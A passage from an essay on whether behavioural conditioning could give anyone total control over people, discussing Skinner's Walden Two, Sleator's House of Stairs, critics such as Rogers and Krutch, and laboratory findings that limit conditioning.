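There is a good deal of truth in this. Parents affect their children whether they mean to or not, like the mother in Skinner's example who taught her child to shout. Schools and taxes also affect people, even if nobody thinks about how. But "control" has two senses in this argument. In one sense, anything that affects behaviour controls it, including the weather and the fallen branch. In the other, a controller has a result in mind and adjusts what he does until he gets it. The first kind of control is certainly unavoidable, but people object to the second kind, which can be avoided.

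The total-control argument makes the same unjustified step when it moves from "all behaviour has causes" to "someone can control it". The weather has causes, but nobody can decide whether it will rain on a given day. To control something, a person must know which causes matter, be able to change them, and be able to predict what the change will do. Skinner himself described causes that do not meet all these conditions. He accepted that the season of a person's birth and their genes may help to determine what they do, but said that such causes are of little use for control because nobody can alter them afterwards. He also thought that events in the nervous system come just before every act, but that we may never have the information about them in time to predict a particular act.

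It is also a fallacy to infer a single controller from many separate influences. Even if, for each thing a person does, someone such as a parent, an employer or a stranger could have changed it, it does not follow that one person could have changed everything. That conclusion also requires that a single agent could gather all those influences, which is a claim about power and organisation that determinism neither supports nor rules out.

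Determinism matters less to this question than either side tended to assume. A casino only needs to shift the odds, without knowing what any one gambler will do, and it could do that just as well if people had free will in the fullest sense. People could therefore still be manipulated even if determinism, Skinner's first premise, were false, and proving it true would not show that manipulation can be total.

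Skinner held that controllers are themselves controlled. He wrote that when we say one person controls another, we pick out one conspicuous link in a chain of causes and forget to ask what controls the controller. No one is a "prime mover", and even someone who designs a culture does so because a culture has made them a planner. This view is consistent, but it creates a problem for his advice because it gives no reason to expect that the planner's conditioning was any good. Skinner thought the question of who should control was spurious until one had said what the control was for. His own answer was the survival of the group, and he admitted that nobody could predict with certainty who would control the group that survived.

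Even if some control is unavoidable, it can be divided. Skinner discussed this at length in 1953 and saw its appeal. Rival cigarette advertisers spend large sums and mostly cancel each other out, whereas the same money spent on getting people to smoke more might have a marked effect. Opposed agencies in a democracy check one another in a similar way. He thought the greater advantage was that a society with many controllers can try new methods locally without putting everything at risk. A totalitarian state is weak, he wrote, because a mistake may destroy the whole culture.

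## Walden Two and House of Stairs

In 1948, five years before he wrote about the advantages of having many controllers, Skinner published *Walden Two*, a novel about a community run by six people, which he meant as a utopia. In *House of Stairs* (1974), a science-fiction novel for teenagers by the American writer William Sleator, scientists shut five orphans in a building where a machine feeds them for behaving as the scientists want. Skinner and Sleator both assume that reinforcement works on people roughly as it works on pigeons, but they put very different people in charge of it. Neither book is evidence about conditioning, because a novelist decides how the experiment turns out, but both describe their methods in enough detail for a reader to check them against laboratory research.

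### How Walden Two works

Skinner got the idea for *Walden Two* from a dinner-party conversation in 1945 about the society that young men were coming home to after the war. He usually wrote slowly and carefully, but he finished the book in seven weeks, according to *Introduction to B. F. Skinner*. He described writing it as a kind of self-therapy, an attempt to reconcile two sides of himself. These became the narrator, Burris, a cautious psychology professor, and Frazier, the clever, boastful and touchy founder of the community. Burris visits with Castle, a philosophy professor, two young veterans and the veterans' girlfriends. For most of the book, Frazier shows them round and argues with Castle.

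Nearly a thousand people live in Walden Two. The community gives them food and housing, and in return they owe it labour credits, which take about four hours a day to earn. Unpleasant jobs earn more credits per hour, so someone who deals with the waste finishes sooner. Members can change jobs from day to day. The community raises the children together, and custom forbids thanking anyone personally, because credit for work belongs to the group. *Potential Contributions of Behavior Analysis to Research on Pro-environmental Behavior* notes that the members also save energy, share equipment and stagger their hours to make better use of space, which was unusual for the 1940s. They treat every custom as an experiment and change it if something else works better.

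A board of six Planners, usually three men and three women, makes policy, settles some disputes and supervises the Managers who run each kind of work. Planners serve for at most ten years. The members do not elect anyone. When a seat on the board opens, the board chooses the successor from two names the Managers supply. The Planners have no police and live like everyone else, and most members never bother to find out who they are.

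Order therefore depends mainly on the training of children, which ends by the age of six. In *Walden Two*, Frazier explains that he could not simply drill them in the rules, because nobody can foresee every situation a person will meet and specify the right act for each one. Instead, he teaches them techniques of self-control that they can use in new situations. This is an attempt at general control, and Skinner takes the difficulty more seriously here than in his passing remarks on generalisation.

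In one lesson, the teachers give each child of three or four a lollipop dusted with powdered sugar, so that a single lick will show. The child may eat it later in the day if it is still unlicked. The teachers ask the children to notice how they feel while they look at the lollipops. Then the teachers hide the lollipops, ask the children whether they feel any happier or less tense, and start a game to distract them. When the teachers repeat the exercise a day or so later, the children all run to put the lollipops in their lockers. In a later version, the children wear the lollipops round their necks for a few hours and have to ignore them.

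Another lesson teaches the children to put up with frustration. They come home tired and hungry from a long walk and must stand for five minutes in front of steaming bowls of soup. At first they may joke or sing, but later they have to wait in silence. Later still, a teacher tosses a coin, and half of them sit down to eat while the others stand for another five minutes. Frazier also mentions increasingly painful electric shocks, and cocoa with less and less sugar in it. If a child cannot cope, the teachers go back a little.

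Skinner also shaped pigeons in small steps, going back when a step failed. The rest of the children's training has no counterpart in a pigeon chamber, because the adults explain what they are doing and the children examine their own reactions. A child who licks the lollipop loses it, and by Skinner's own definition that loss is a mild punishment if it makes licking less frequent. Frazier nevertheless insists that nobody in Walden Two punishes, meaning that the teachers never use something unpleasant to suppress bad behaviour.

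The lollipop lesson also proves less than Frazier thinks. Children who hide a lollipop on the second day have learned to handle that one temptation, but he needs them to resist quite different ones twenty years later with no teacher nearby, and he describes no test of that. Burris asks whether the silent stage of the soup lesson might produce children who resent it quietly. Frazier agrees that this stage is dangerous and says that the teachers follow each child carefully, but he doesn't say how they would detect resentment that a child had learned to hide. To his credit, Skinner has Burris privately conclude that Frazier cannot have tested most of these practices in only ten years and is working on faith.

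### Frazier and Castle

Castle calls the lollipop lesson "sadistic tyranny" and says he would rather be put on the rack than wait for the soup. Frazier answers that children everywhere meet pain and frustration, in amounts that nobody controls, and that a few become brave while many become cowardly or cruel. He cites the English public school of the nineteenth century, which produced brave men by setting up nearly impossible barriers and making the most of the few boys who got over them. Walden Two adjusts the barriers until every child gets over them. This is a fair answer if the children take the delays as lightly as Frazier says, but the reader has only his word for that.

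Castle's objection about ambition is stronger. The community trains its children to take no pleasure in a triumph that means somebody else's failure, and Castle says that Frazier has taken the mainspring out of the watch. Frazier replies that this is an experimental question and that Castle has the wrong answer, but he cites no experiment. Frazier, who founded the community, also admits that his own motive was the wish to dominate, which Walden Two trains out of its children.

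The boldest claim in *Walden Two* is that a careful planner controls people's motives, desires and wishes, which Frazier calls "the inclination to behave", rather than their final behaviour. Skinner has Frazier say that under positive reinforcement people do what they want to do, so they feel free and do not revolt, and the question of freedom never comes up. Frazier presents this as the humane alternative to force.

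Deliberate control appealed to Skinner. He thought that people were controlled in any case, mostly by accident and by threats, and in *Walden Two* he imagined a community where deliberate control brought them leisure, security and good company. By the end of the novel, two of the younger visitors have joined. Castle goes home still convinced that Frazier is a fraud, while Burris gives up his university post and walks back to the community. Time's *Skinner's Utopia*, a 1971 profile, reported that Skinner hoped for a worldwide culture based on the novel's principles, including communal ownership of land and equality between men and women.

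### The story of House of Stairs

Sleator researched behaviour modification extensively before writing *House of Stairs*, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry on the novel. The story is set in a future United States where most people live in huge housing blocks and eat synthetic food. Five sixteen-year-olds from orphanages arrive one at a time in a white space filled with flights of stairs, with no walls and no visible floor. The space contains a toilet, which is also the only source of drinking water, and a machine that sometimes drops pieces of food.

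Peter is timid and escapes into daydreams. Lola is tough and distrusts authority. Blossom, who was rich until her parents died a month ago, is greedy and spiteful. Abigail tries to please everyone, and Oliver is a handsome boy who likes to be in charge. Blossom has found that the machine feeds her when she sticks out her tongue, but the trick does not work for the others and soon stops working for her too. Then the machine feeds the group while they all happen to be moving about. Over the following weeks they work out, movement by movement, a complicated dance that usually gets them fed. The machine starts without warning, so they stay close to it. They get less and less food.

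SuperSummary's study guide to *House of Stairs* describes what happens after the dance stops working. The others turn on Lola over unkind things she has said about them, and during the quarrel the machine starts up. They dance and eat, then try to work out what set it off. They find no pattern until Oliver, annoyed by Abigail's whining, pulls her hair, and the machine starts again at once. Lola realises that they will now eat only if they hurt one another.

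Peter and Lola agree to refuse. According to SuperSummary, when the machine next comes on, all five start dancing by reflex, including Peter and Lola. Peter stops himself and gets Lola to walk away with him. They move to another landing and begin to starve. The other three hit each other, steal each other's food and look for new ways to be cruel, and when they run short of ideas they attack Peter and Lola. Close to death, Lola decides to go back to the machine for food, and Peter goes with her. Before they reach the others, Dr Lawrence, the scientist in charge, stops the experiment and sends an elevator to fetch all five.

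Lawrence explains that the building is a prototype "reinforcement center". According to Kirkus Reviews' 1974 review of *House of Stairs*, it is meant to train an elite corps, under a contract with the President, to follow any order without question and without getting caught. Lawrence is pleased with Blossom, Abigail and Oliver and plans to train them further. He will send Peter and Lola to live among other misfits. When the five leave the hospital, a traffic light turns green, and Blossom, Abigail and Oliver begin to dance.

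### The food machine in laboratory terms

Lawrence begins with hunger, as Skinner did. Food is the reinforcer, and it works because the five have nothing else to eat. Ness (2011), in *The Power of Hunger and Stairs*, notes that the machine gives them enough to survive but not enough to satisfy them. The machine's lights are a discriminative stimulus, since dancing brings food only while the machine is on. The scientists shape the dance by rewarding loose movement at first and later only a more exact routine. Because the scientists do not reward every performance, the five keep dancing through many unrewarded attempts.

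The training in cruelty is more ingenious. When Oliver pulls Abigail's hair, the lights come on, the lights set off the dance, and the dance brings the food. By this time the lights have come before food so often that they can reinforce behaviour themselves, like the dog trainer's click. They can mark the cruel act as it happens, which a meal several minutes later could not do. Lawrence also does not have to wait long for behaviour to reward. Extinction makes even pigeons restless, and the five starving teenagers soon start to quarrel when their dance stops bringing food.

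Most of *House of Stairs* is believable. Hungry people will learn a routine for food and keep it up after the food stops, and some will hurt others to eat. The machine is harder to believe. A simple device can detect a peck because it closes a switch, but cruelty takes many forms, and somebody has to recognise each one. The scientists must therefore be watching and judging all the time. If they judge only by outward acts, they may also reward a betrayal that two hungry people have staged.

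Ness was most disturbed by Abigail, who starts out kind and ends up vicious. Oliver and Blossom had a nasty streak before they arrived, so the machine only had to bring it out. Abigail's case looks more like control of motives, but her behaviour on the landing doesn't show whether she has come to enjoy cruelty or is frightened and hurts people in order to eat. To tell, one would have to see how she treats people when she is safe and well fed. Kirkus Reviews calls all three "vicious, untrusting robots" by the end, and Sleator implies that the change lasts, but this is an assumption of the plot that nothing in the training procedure guarantees.

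Sleator goes well beyond laboratory findings when he has all five lose the ability to tell red from green, so that they see only a light. Real conditioning has a weaker effect. A pigeon that has received grain under both colours will peck at both, but it can still see the difference, and an experimenter can teach it to peck at only one. These teenagers have used the words "red" and "green" since early childhood, and nothing in Skinner's results suggests that a few weeks of dancing to a machine's lights would make them unable to tell the colours apart.

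The dance at the traffic light is partly plausible. Skinner's pigeons still pecked six years after training, so a learned response can outlast a long gap. But those birds were back in front of the disc, while the three teenagers have been eating hospital food and are standing in a street where almost nothing except a coloured light resembles the house of stairs. Even a slight change of colour made Guttman's pigeons peck less. It is easier to believe that the teenagers would begin to dance, or take a few steps, than that they would perform the whole routine. Two details support Sleator's ending. The teenagers have not yet learned that lights outside the building bring no food. They are also together, and in the building the sight of the others starting to dance was part of the situation in which dancing brought food.

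The ending also counts against Lawrence. He wanted agents who would carry out any order discreetly, but he has produced three people who dance in public when a light changes. Ness expects them to be fairly useless as spies. Their training included no orders in words and no rewards for keeping secrets. Lawrence got observed control, but the part of the training that carried over to the street was of no use to him.

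### What the two resisters prove

The plot does not support Encyclopedia.com's view of Lola and Peter as the real winners, people whom nobody can condition. They had learned the dance as well as the others had, and both began it when the lights came on. Moving to another landing, away from the machine, helped them resist. The lesson is the same as with the lollipop, that the surest way to resist a temptation is to put it out of reach. They also kept each other going. Kirkus Reviews observed that Lola uses positive reinforcement to strengthen Peter's resolve, and that she later tells the doctor rewards work better than punishments, a view Skinner shared.

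Refusal obstructs a controller who works by reward, because nobody can reinforce an act that never occurs. People who train AI systems meet the same difficulty. But hunger was overcoming the refusal, and Lola was on her way back to the landing when Lawrence stopped the experiment. The story therefore shows only that two people held out almost until they died, against a scientist who wanted them alive. A more patient or more ruthless scientist would have seen Lola return. A more skilful one might have brought her back sooner by feeding her for small concessions, such as coming a few steps closer, as Frazier's teachers go back to an easier stage when a child fails.

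Lawrence would have learned little about Lola's motives even from her return. According to SuperSummary, Lola goes back because she is dying, while Peter goes because he has come to care more about supporting her than about defeating the machine.

Skinner could fairly have disowned Lawrence, who relies on starvation and locked doors. Walden Two feeds everybody, so its Planners do not use hunger to make adults obey, and a member who dislikes the place can leave. But these differences come from Frazier's aims and the community's rules, neither of which follows from the principles of reinforcement. Chomsky made this point more harshly in The New York Review of Books, arguing that Skinner's science had so little content that it suited a libertarian as well as a fascist.

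The best-known dystopias depend on other methods. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), nurses pair books and flowers with sirens and electric shocks until babies shrink from the books and flowers, a method Huxley links to Pavlov. The state also engineers embryos, plays slogans to sleeping children and keeps adults content with a drug. In Anthony Burgess's *A Clockwork Orange* (1962), doctors inject a violent young man with a drug that makes him ill while they show him violent films, until violence sickens him. Like Pavlov's dogs, he is conditioned regardless of what he does. The government in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) relies on surveillance and torture. Its torturer makes pain depend on the prisoner's answers, which is some operant conditioning, but all of it works by terror. *House of Stairs* is closer to Skinner's laboratory than these books are, because its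 victims earn their food by what they do.

### Why readers took the utopia for a dystopia

Many readers group *Walden Two* with dystopian novels like *House of Stairs*. *Time* wrote in 1971 that Skinner's ideas raised the spectre of an Orwellian society that might really come about. Skinner invited the comparison himself by assigning his novel to Harvard students alongside Huxley's and Orwell's. He later wrote a sequel, "News From Nowhere, 1984", in which Orwell visits Walden Two under his real name, Eric Blair, and admires how it manages without an institutional government.

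The critic Joseph Wood Krutch made one of the first full attacks on *Walden Two* in *The Measure of Man* (1953). Krutch had written a biography of Henry David Thoreau, whose *Walden* gave Skinner his title, and he called Skinner's community an ignoble utopia. In his view, people conditioned to be content have lost the power to judge and choose for themselves, which is worth more than contentment. He also thought that Frazier could not show that his values were better than a tyrant's. If all values come from conditioning, the tyrant's have the same origin, and the tyrant could use the same techniques.

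Skinner answered the first charge bluntly, writing in an extract posted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation that rejecting science to save "a loved but inaccurate conception of man" would be an unworthy retreat. He also rejected the idea that people in a designed culture would be passive. In "Freedom and the Control of Men", an essay the foundation also quotes, he looked forward to a time when people would seldom "have" to do anything and would still show energy and imagination. He thought people agreed on enough values to begin, for instance that health is better than illness. That agreement may be enough to choose between Frazier and Lawrence, but it is not enough to resolve the disputes among decent people that a Planner would also have to settle.

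Carl Rogers, the psychotherapist whom Skinner had quoted on subtle control, took up the argument. *Science* printed both sides as Rogers and Skinner (1956), *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior*. Rogers did not doubt that the power to control behavior was coming. In *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, he had described psychology as becoming an "if-then" science and warned that few people knew how far it had advanced. He cited research in which people went along with a mistaken judgement, and many of them believed the false report they gave.

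Rogers argued that science can show how to reach a goal, but somebody has to choose the goal first, and that choice lies outside the science. If planners condition a whole population to serve their goal, nobody will be left who can choose a better one. Rogers wanted psychologists to use the same knowledge to make people more able to direct themselves, as he tried to do with his patients.

Skinner replied that people have always disliked open attempts at control, and that his critics' only objection to Walden Two was that someone had planned it. If explorers had found a remote people who worked four hours a day and lived in peace and plenty, he argued, the same critics would have held them up as a model. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to planning itself, but it does not answer Rogers's worry. Although customs that arise by accident can be as bad as any plan, they have no planner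 who can treat every complaint as a fault in the person complaining and train it away. Skinner's safeguard was constant experiment, but in Walden Two the people who run the experiments also decide what counts as success.

The two men argued again in 1962, at greater length, and *A Dialogue on Education and Control* (Skinner and Rogers, 1976) is a recording of that conversation. Rogers still held that people have an inner experience of choice beyond the circumstances that control them, and Time quoted his complaint that Skinner had never been willing to recognise it. In a later remark posted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner agreed that people feel free when they do what they want, but asked why they want it.

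A person can accept that all wants have causes and still care who arranges them. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner explained freedom as escape from harmful things, as when a sneeze clears an irritant from the air passages or a confined person struggles to get out. On that account reward cannot threaten freedom, because it gives nobody anything to escape from, and this is why Frazier can say that the question of freedom never arises. Skinner's critics meant by freedom the ability to examine one's own wants and turn against some of them. The children in *Walden Two* do learn to resist impulses, but Frazier openly says that control "always rests in the last analysis in the hands of society", so they learn to master their appetites to serve a code they had no part in writing.

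### Who controls the Planners

Castle finally accuses Frazier of being a despot. Frazier first replies that democracy is no better. In an extract reprinted by Education Week as *Walden Two* (1990), he tells Castle that democracy is a child of despotism because it carries out the will of the majority, and that his heart goes out to "the everlasting minority". He also argues that the Planners have no force to use. They keep their influence only while the members are happy, so a Planner who makes life worse loses power to the same degree.

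Skinner kept working on the problem after the novel. He gave a chapter to utopias in *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969), and in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* he argued that we should look at what happens to controllers when they control badly, instead of looking for benevolent ones. He thought the best arrangement makes the controller a member of the group, so he has to live with the results. Walden Two meets this condition fairly well, because the Planners eat the same food as everyone else, do their share of the work, and go back to being ordinary members after ten years.

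These checks would restrain a greedy Planner but do less about a mistaken one, and the members could not vote either of them out. Changing the constitution takes a unanimous vote of the Planners and two-thirds of the Managers, and the rest of the community has no say. Instead, the members' happiness is supposed to show when something has gone wrong. But Frazier also claims to control what people want. To the extent that this is possible, a Planner could make the members content with a worse life, and their contentment would be weaker evidence that the community is run well.

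Skinner might answer that people raised in Walden Two would not want to dominate anyone, so later Planners would be safe. That answer cannot apply to the first generation, who design the training before anyone has been through it. Frazier admits that he belongs to that generation in every sense, and many people who later founded real communities modeled on Walden Two identified with him.

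## What conditioning has failed to do in animals and people

In both novels, a trainer who controls the rewards can get more or less the behaviour he wants. Keller Breland and his wife Marian, both students of Skinner, tested that assumption on a large scale. Keller was in the flour mill when Skinner first shaped a pigeon by hand. In 1947 the couple opened a company to train animals for fairs, advertisers and television. It trained more than 15,000 animals of 140 species over 47 years, according to CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*. The couple's first report on the business, in 1951, was wholly optimistic. Ten years and some 6,000 animals later, *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) described a series of failures that their training as behaviourists had not led them to expect.

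### Animals that stopped earning their food

For one display, the Brelands wanted a raccoon to put money in a piggy bank. The raccoon soon learned to pick up a coin for food. When it also had to drop the coin into a metal box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When the Brelands then required two coins, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing brought no food, yet it kept getting worse, and the Brelands gave up the display.

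Pigs did well for longer. A pig learned to carry large wooden coins several feet to a bank, earning food for every four or five coins, and at first it ran back eagerly for the next one. Over the following weeks it slowed down, dropping the coin on the way, pushing it along with its snout, tossing it in the air and dropping it again, until it needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. The Brelands suspected that the pig was not hungry enough, but the problem got worse even when they made the pig much hungrier. In the end it worked too slowly to earn a day's food, and the same happened with one pig after another.

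The Brelands recognised the movements as feeding behaviour. Pigs root for food, and raccoons rub and wash theirs, which may strip the shell from a crayfish. About a fifth of the chickens that had to peck a plastic capsule off a slide instead dragged the capsules into the cage and hammered them on the floor, as if breaking open a seed pod or killing a grub. The Brelands called this shift from learned towards innate behaviour instinctive drift. After the coins and capsules had come before food many times, the animals seem to have begun treating them as food, much as Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons pecked when a feed was due.

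One case looked more like the superstition Skinner reported in pigeons. More than half the chickens that only had to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds scratched at it vigorously, and a single bird might make over 10,000 needless scratches in a three-hour working day. The Brelands allowed that accidental reinforcement could explain this, but *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, a later review, found little support for accidental reinforcement in either laboratory or applied research. Chickens also scratch the ground before they eat, so the scratching may be another case of instinctive drift.

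These failures count against the premise that a controller can produce behaviour by arranging reinforcement. The Brelands decided when the pig ate and what it had to do first, yet it began rooting instead of carrying, an act it had already mastered. Rooting took more effort than carrying and delayed the food, so reinforcement should have favoured carrying. Increasing hunger, Dr Lawrence's method in *House of Stairs*, made the problem worse. The problem also appeared late, so a trainer who judged the results after a week or two would have reported success.

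Some behaviourists took the paper to mean that the Brelands had abandoned operant conditioning. In a 2001 interview with CattleDog Publishing, Marian Breland Bailey said this was a misreading, one that Skinner had shared at first. She and her husband had only wanted psychologists to look at what different animals do. They went on training by reinforcement and worked around the problem. They exhibited the scratching chickens as dancers, with a toy jukebox. Raccoons that would not part with a coin would readily put a basketball in a basket, since a ball that size is hard to rub and dip. Skinner had granted in 1953 that inheritance limits control, and he wrote about it at length in later life. He said that natural selection prepares an organism only for "a future that resembles the selecting past".

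That reply defends operant conditioning as a technique but somewhat weakens the argument for total control. A trainer who switches to a basketball because he cannot train a raccoon to use a coin has changed his own goal to suit the animal. However, the Brelands offered case histories with few failure rates and no control groups, and they had successfully trained thousands of animals. The cases they described in detail all involved food, mostly with small objects that the animal could treat as food. We cannot tell from these cases which trained habits a person would drift away from, or what they would drift towards.

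### Which consequences work on which cues

In 1956 the learning researcher Gregory Kimble wrote that an organism can be conditioned to do just about anything it is capable of, in response to any stimulus it can perceive. Myers quotes him in a psychology textbook to show what most researchers then believed. John Garcia came across contrary evidence while studying low doses of radiation. The radiation seemed to have very little effect on his rats, except that they drank less in the radiation chamber. Domjan (2015) explains in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that Garcia's clue was the drinking bottles, which were plastic in the chamber and glass in the home cages. The water may therefore have tasted slightly different in the chamber, and the rats may have been avoiding a taste that had come before illness.

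In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave thirsty rats water sweetened with saccharin. The rats' licks at the spout also set off a light and a noise, which became known as bright, noisy water. Some of the rats then got a shock to the feet, and others were made ill by radiation or an injection of lithium. After several rounds, the experimenters tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The shocked rats avoided the bright, noisy water much more than the sweet water, and the rats that had been ill showed the opposite pattern.

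Neither cue and neither punishment can have been too weak to produce learning, because the sick rats learned to avoid the taste and the shocked rats learned to avoid the light and noise. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers complaining of too many treatments and others of too few. He and his colleagues then repeated the experiment with food pellets, using size and taste as the two cues. Shock made the rats avoid pellets of a particular size, and illness made them avoid pellets with a particular taste.

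The critics' one good objection was that Garcia and Koelling had used no control groups. A rat that has recently been ill might be wary of any new taste, even one unrelated to the illness. In 1981 Van Miller and Michael Domjan confirmed that this happens, though they could no longer detect the effect six hours later. They then designed an experiment that ruled out this wariness as the explanation. Each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and afterwards received either lithium, to make it ill, or a shock. The next day it received the other treatment, so all these rats had experienced both illness and shock before the test. On the sixth day, the rats almost completely refused to lick when the spout produced a light that had come before shock or a taste that had come before illness. They showed no sign of having learned to associate light with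 illness or taste with shock.

Someone trying to control behavior therefore needs more than a strong punishment. A shock that teaches a rat to avoid a light may not teach it to avoid a taste. The delay at which learning still works also varies. Skinner warned that a reinforcer loses much of its effect if it is delayed by one second, but rats learn to avoid a taste even when illness follows four to six hours later. In *A Clockwork Orange*, doctors make a man ill while he watches violent films. If people learned as Garcia's rats did, he would be more likely to develop an aversion to his last meal than to violence. People rely on sight more than rats do, so the doctors might succeed anyway, but they could not predict this from a general law of conditioning.

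A follower of Skinner can answer that Skinner always told experimenters to find out what reinforces an act by trying it, and that a controller could do the same. The constraint is also not absolute, since Domjan notes that other researchers have taught rats to avoid a taste paired with shock under very different conditions. But the argument for total control then depends on the further premise that for every act or attitude a controller might want, some consequence will produce it, and nobody has shown this.

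### What rats learn without reward

Thorndike thought that reward stamps in a movement without the animal expecting anything. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik tested whether rats learn only what reward stamps in. They put hungry rats through a maze of fourteen T-shaped junctions once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found food there only from the eleventh day on.

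According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had been finding food from the start. Ormrod (2008) adds that they went on to do better. If reward produced the learning, they should have begun to improve on day 11 and caught up gradually. Instead, a single meal was enough to bring out what they had learned in ten days of wandering about. This is called latent learning, because it does not show until the animal has a reason to use it.

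A controller therefore cannot limit what people learn to what he rewards. A prisoner whose guards reward only obedience will also learn when the guards change shifts, and they may not find out until he uses this knowledge. A record of someone's rewarded behaviour is thus a poor guide to what that person can do.

In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and objected that many present these experiments as proof that learning needs no reinforcement, which goes too far. Ormrod notes that the unfed rats improved somewhat before any food appeared, and a behaviourist can suggest that something else reinforced them, such as getting out of the maze. Jensen also considers it a mistake to say that Skinner thought reinforcement was necessary for learning. If Jensen is right, latent learning refutes Thorndike more than Skinner. It is still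 a problem for anyone who wants to control a whole mind through reinforcement, because if people can learn without reinforcement, someone who controls it does not control everything they learn.

Tolman's explanation was that the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze. Many psychologists treat this as the start of a revolt against behaviourism, but Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman was taking sides in a dispute among behaviourists. Some of the evidence for the map has been hard to replicate. In 1946 Tolman and his colleagues reported that rats trained on a roundabout route could choose a path pointing straight at the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* examined 46 attempts to repeat this in twelve studies, and only a few succeeded. These failures do not affect the 1930 result, which requires a rat to know the route it has walked but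 not to work out a shortcut.

### Whether a rat presses for the food

A later experiment, by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in 1981, comes closer to the question of motives. They wanted to know whether a rat presses a lever because food has strengthened the pressing or because the rat expects food that it wants. The method is called outcome devaluation, and it works like this:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for sugar pellets.
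2. Away from the lever, the experimenters give the rats pellets and then inject lithium chloride, which makes them ill. After a few rounds the rats eat far fewer pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and the same injections on separate days, and goes on liking the pellets.
3. The rats go back to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and the experimenters count the presses.

The lever had to deliver nothing in the last step, or the rats could have found out by experience that pressing now led to something nasty. Without pellets, they could only combine what they already knew, that pressing produced pellets and that pellets were disgusting. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. The rats that had turned against the pellets still pressed less than the others. If the food had only strengthened the habit of pressing, both groups should have pressed equally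 often.

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) calls this clear evidence that food does more than strengthen a response. The effect also occurs without making animals ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice could fill up on a flavoured drink for 45 minutes before the test. Those with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had been working for than after drinking a different one.

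A controller who rewards an animal with pellets therefore depends on it continuing to want them, which someone else may change. An employee may work hard for a bonus until an inheritance makes the money unimportant. Skinner could correctly reply that the illness, like the inheritance, is part of the subject's history, so outside causes still explain the behaviour. The experiment does not refute determinism, but predicting how often the rat will press requires knowing both its history of pressing and what it has since learned about the food.

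Some behaviour continues regardless of what the animal now wants, which is more encouraging for a controller. After enough practice, rats keep pressing a lever for pellets they would refuse to eat, which psychologists call a habit. Bouton reports that in ordinary lever training, a habit can form after about 360 rewarded presses. He and his colleagues found no habit when a 30-second tone signalled that pressing might earn food and the rats got food during only about half the tones. Even after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, these rats pressed less if the experimenters had turned them against the pellets. Habits did form when the rats got at least one pellet during every tone.

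Bouton thinks that an animal stops paying attention to what it is doing once the reward is certain. Occasional reward makes behaviour last longer after the rewards stop, but if he is right, it may also keep the animal working for the reward itself, which would leave a controller dependent on what the animal wants. The rule has exceptions, since habits formed whether or not the reward was certain when the signal was a lever sliding into the box. Habits can also lapse, because an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a rat's pressing depend again on whether it wants the pellets. Habit also falls well short of control over motives, because a rat that presses by habit has not come to want anything new.

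### What extinction leaves behind

Remaking an adult requires removing old behaviour as well as building new behaviour. Skinner preferred to remove old behaviour by extinction, but a pigeon that has stopped pecking may still remember what it learned.

In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) reported four experiments showing that an extinguished behaviour can return when the setting changes, which is called renewal. Rats first earned pellets by pressing a lever, on a variable-interval schedule averaging 30 seconds. In the basic version, they then went into a different box, where pressing brought nothing, until they pressed much less. Back in the first box, they started pressing again, though they still got no pellets. The boxes need not differ much. In other renewal experiments, described in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised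 Rescorla-Wagner Models*, they differed in such things as smell, wall decoration and the spacing of the bars on the floor.

Bouton and colleagues found that pressing also returned in a third box, where the rats had never earned food, so its return did not depend on the first box reminding them of food. Pressing returned even when training and extinction had both taken place in one box and the test took place in a new one, so leaving the place of extinction was enough. The rats evidently still had what they had learned first. Extinction had also taught them that pressing no longer produced food in that box, and they applied this second lesson mainly there.

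Old behaviour can also come back in other ways. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, studied two of them in people. Spontaneous recovery is the return of a behaviour after time away from the extinction procedure. Resurgence is its return when the rewards for a replacement behaviour get worse.

These findings cast doubt on the premise that what a person learns carries over and lasts. Extinction is a kind of learning that carries over poorly to new settings. If a camp stopped inmates from voicing their old opinions by making sure that nobody ever responded, the inmates might voice them again as soon as they went home. Similarly, exposure therapy, in which patients face something they fear until the fear fades, works less well after a change of setting. The persistence of early training would help a controller who was the first to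 teach someone, but most controllers meet people whom somebody else has already taught.

Behaviour analysts, who apply Skinner's methods to people, can treat severe problem behaviour that returns in a new place or with a new therapist. *The Need to Distinguish between “Lapse” and “Relapse”* points out that the increase is temporary and that continuing an effective treatment gets rid of it. This is good for patients, but a controller would have to follow people into each new setting or find others there to keep up the treatment.

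### When rewards reduce interest

Promising a reward for an activity that someone already enjoys can make them do it less once the reward is gone. In *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) studied 51 children aged three to five who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They told some of the children that they could win a "Good Player" certificate, with a gold seal and a ribbon, by drawing for a visitor. Others drew without being promised anything and received the certificate as a surprise, and the rest drew and received nothing. One to two weeks later, the teachers put out the pens during ordinary play and offered no certificates. The children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for those who had received nothing and 18 per cent for those who had received a surprise.

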